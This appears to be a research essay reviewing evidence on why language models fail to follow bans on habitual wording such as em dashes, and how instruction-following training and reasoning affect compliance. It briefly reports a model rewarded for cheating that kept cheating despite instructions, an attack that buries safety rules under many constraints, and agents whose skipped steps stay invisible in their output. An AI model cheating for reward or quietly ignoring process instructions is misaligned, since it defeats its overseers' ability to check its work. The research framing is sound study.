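The best evidence comes from *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), which compared programming rules that fit a model's habits with rules that oppose them. Models obeyed more than 99% of the time when a rule matched the code they would normally write. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against their usual approach, and rewriting those rules in a more compact form made no difference. Some of the 99% is automatic, because a model can obey a rule that matches its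 habits by writing as it normally would. But models still broke the rules that required a change more often, as this reading predicts.

The evidence from Zhao and colleagues' cheating experiment is more dramatic. Their model still cheated in more than half of its answers when the prompt told it not to. But the researchers had rewarded cheating directly and had not trained the model to obey instructions against it.

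Freeburg draws a similar conclusion from em dashes and attributes the differences between models to how deeply RLHF embedded the habit. The counts can't establish this. Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes by default nearly as often as GPT-4.1, yet it stopped completely when told to. Its habit may have been less deeply embedded, or its developers may have trained it better to follow such requests.

### Or had developers simply not trained for the request?

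That second possibility is less worrying, since the habits may persist only because developers hadn't trained models to suppress them on request. Kruthof suggests that keeping to constraints may be trainable, because models differ greatly on identical prompts.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested targeted training on a version of Tülu 3 8B that had already gone through preference tuning. They used reinforcement learning to reward answers that passed a program's checks for obeying the rules. The training used IFEval's 25 types of rule and 29 new ones, but none from IFBench.

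| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all rules | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFEval, rules about keywords | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| IFBench, all rules | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| AlpacaEval, general answer quality | 33.5% | 21.3% |

Violations fell by more than three-quarters in the keyword group, which includes IFEval's ban on listed words and rules that require certain words. The IFBench score also rose by 19 points, which shows that training on some rules helped with others.

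Reasoning can help models follow instructions without further training. Xu and colleagues found that switching it on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% on ComplexIF, twice the improvement from increasing the model's size from 4 to 27 billion parameters. But *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 followed instructions slightly less well with reasoning, in a test with only 57 prompts.

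The two readings are largely compatible. If a model needs special training before it obeys a ban, the instruction alone was too weak. The main disagreement is about whether training on some bans also protects against habits that developers haven't noticed.

So far, training models to follow such instructions seems to only partly solve the problem. Pyatkin and colleagues' training removed 59% of the failures on IFEval, whose rule types it had covered, but only 26% of those on IFBench. Removing keyword rules from the training was also one of the two changes that most reduced the IFEval score, so practice with other rules didn't fully replace practice with keyword rules. When told not to mention a new topic, Castricato and colleagues' trained models still mentioned it about half as often as they did without the ban. These models were all fairly small, and larger ones may generalise better.

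This kind of training also made the model's answers less appealing overall, as the fall in its AlpacaEval score shows. Pyatkin and colleagues found that their trained models tended to prioritize the rule over the task. If someone asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, such a model may follow the rule but produce a poor recipe. The researchers suggest adding a reward model trained on preferences to counter this, but that could bring back the kind of reward that encourages verbal habits.

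A better experiment would give copies of one model an artificial habit of overusing one word, at several strengths, as Zhao and colleagues did at one strength with goblins. Researchers would train every copy to obey many bans, none of them on that word, and then ban the word. If violations fell close to zero in every copy, a lack of such training would be enough to explain today's failures. If the copies with the strongest habits still used the word, general training in obeying bans would not be enough to prevent them.

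### Does this apply to more serious instructions?

Vasileva suggests that an attacker could weaken a model's safety rules by burying them under many other constraints. But none of the 36 types of rule in her test concerned safety, and rules about form may not compete with safety training in the same way. Kruthof is more cautious and says the results are not a general assessment of safety.

A ban on em dashes differs from an instruction such as "do not delete these files" in ways that affect how often it fails. An essay gives a model dozens of chances to use an em dash, while an agent may have only a few chances to delete a file. Software can also block the deletion or require a person's approval. Developers can reasonably put much more effort into preventing deletions than em dashes, since a stray em dash does no harm. But a single deletion can do lasting damage, so a success rate that would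 be excellent for punctuation could be unacceptable for deletions.

A model that obeys style rules won't necessarily obey instructions about its conduct either. Anyone can count em dashes in an answer, but many important instructions concern how a model does its work. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of telling an agent to read each file individually. The final text may look the same whether or not the agent did so, and tests such as IFEval examine only the text. To check this instruction, researchers would need a record of which files the agent opened.
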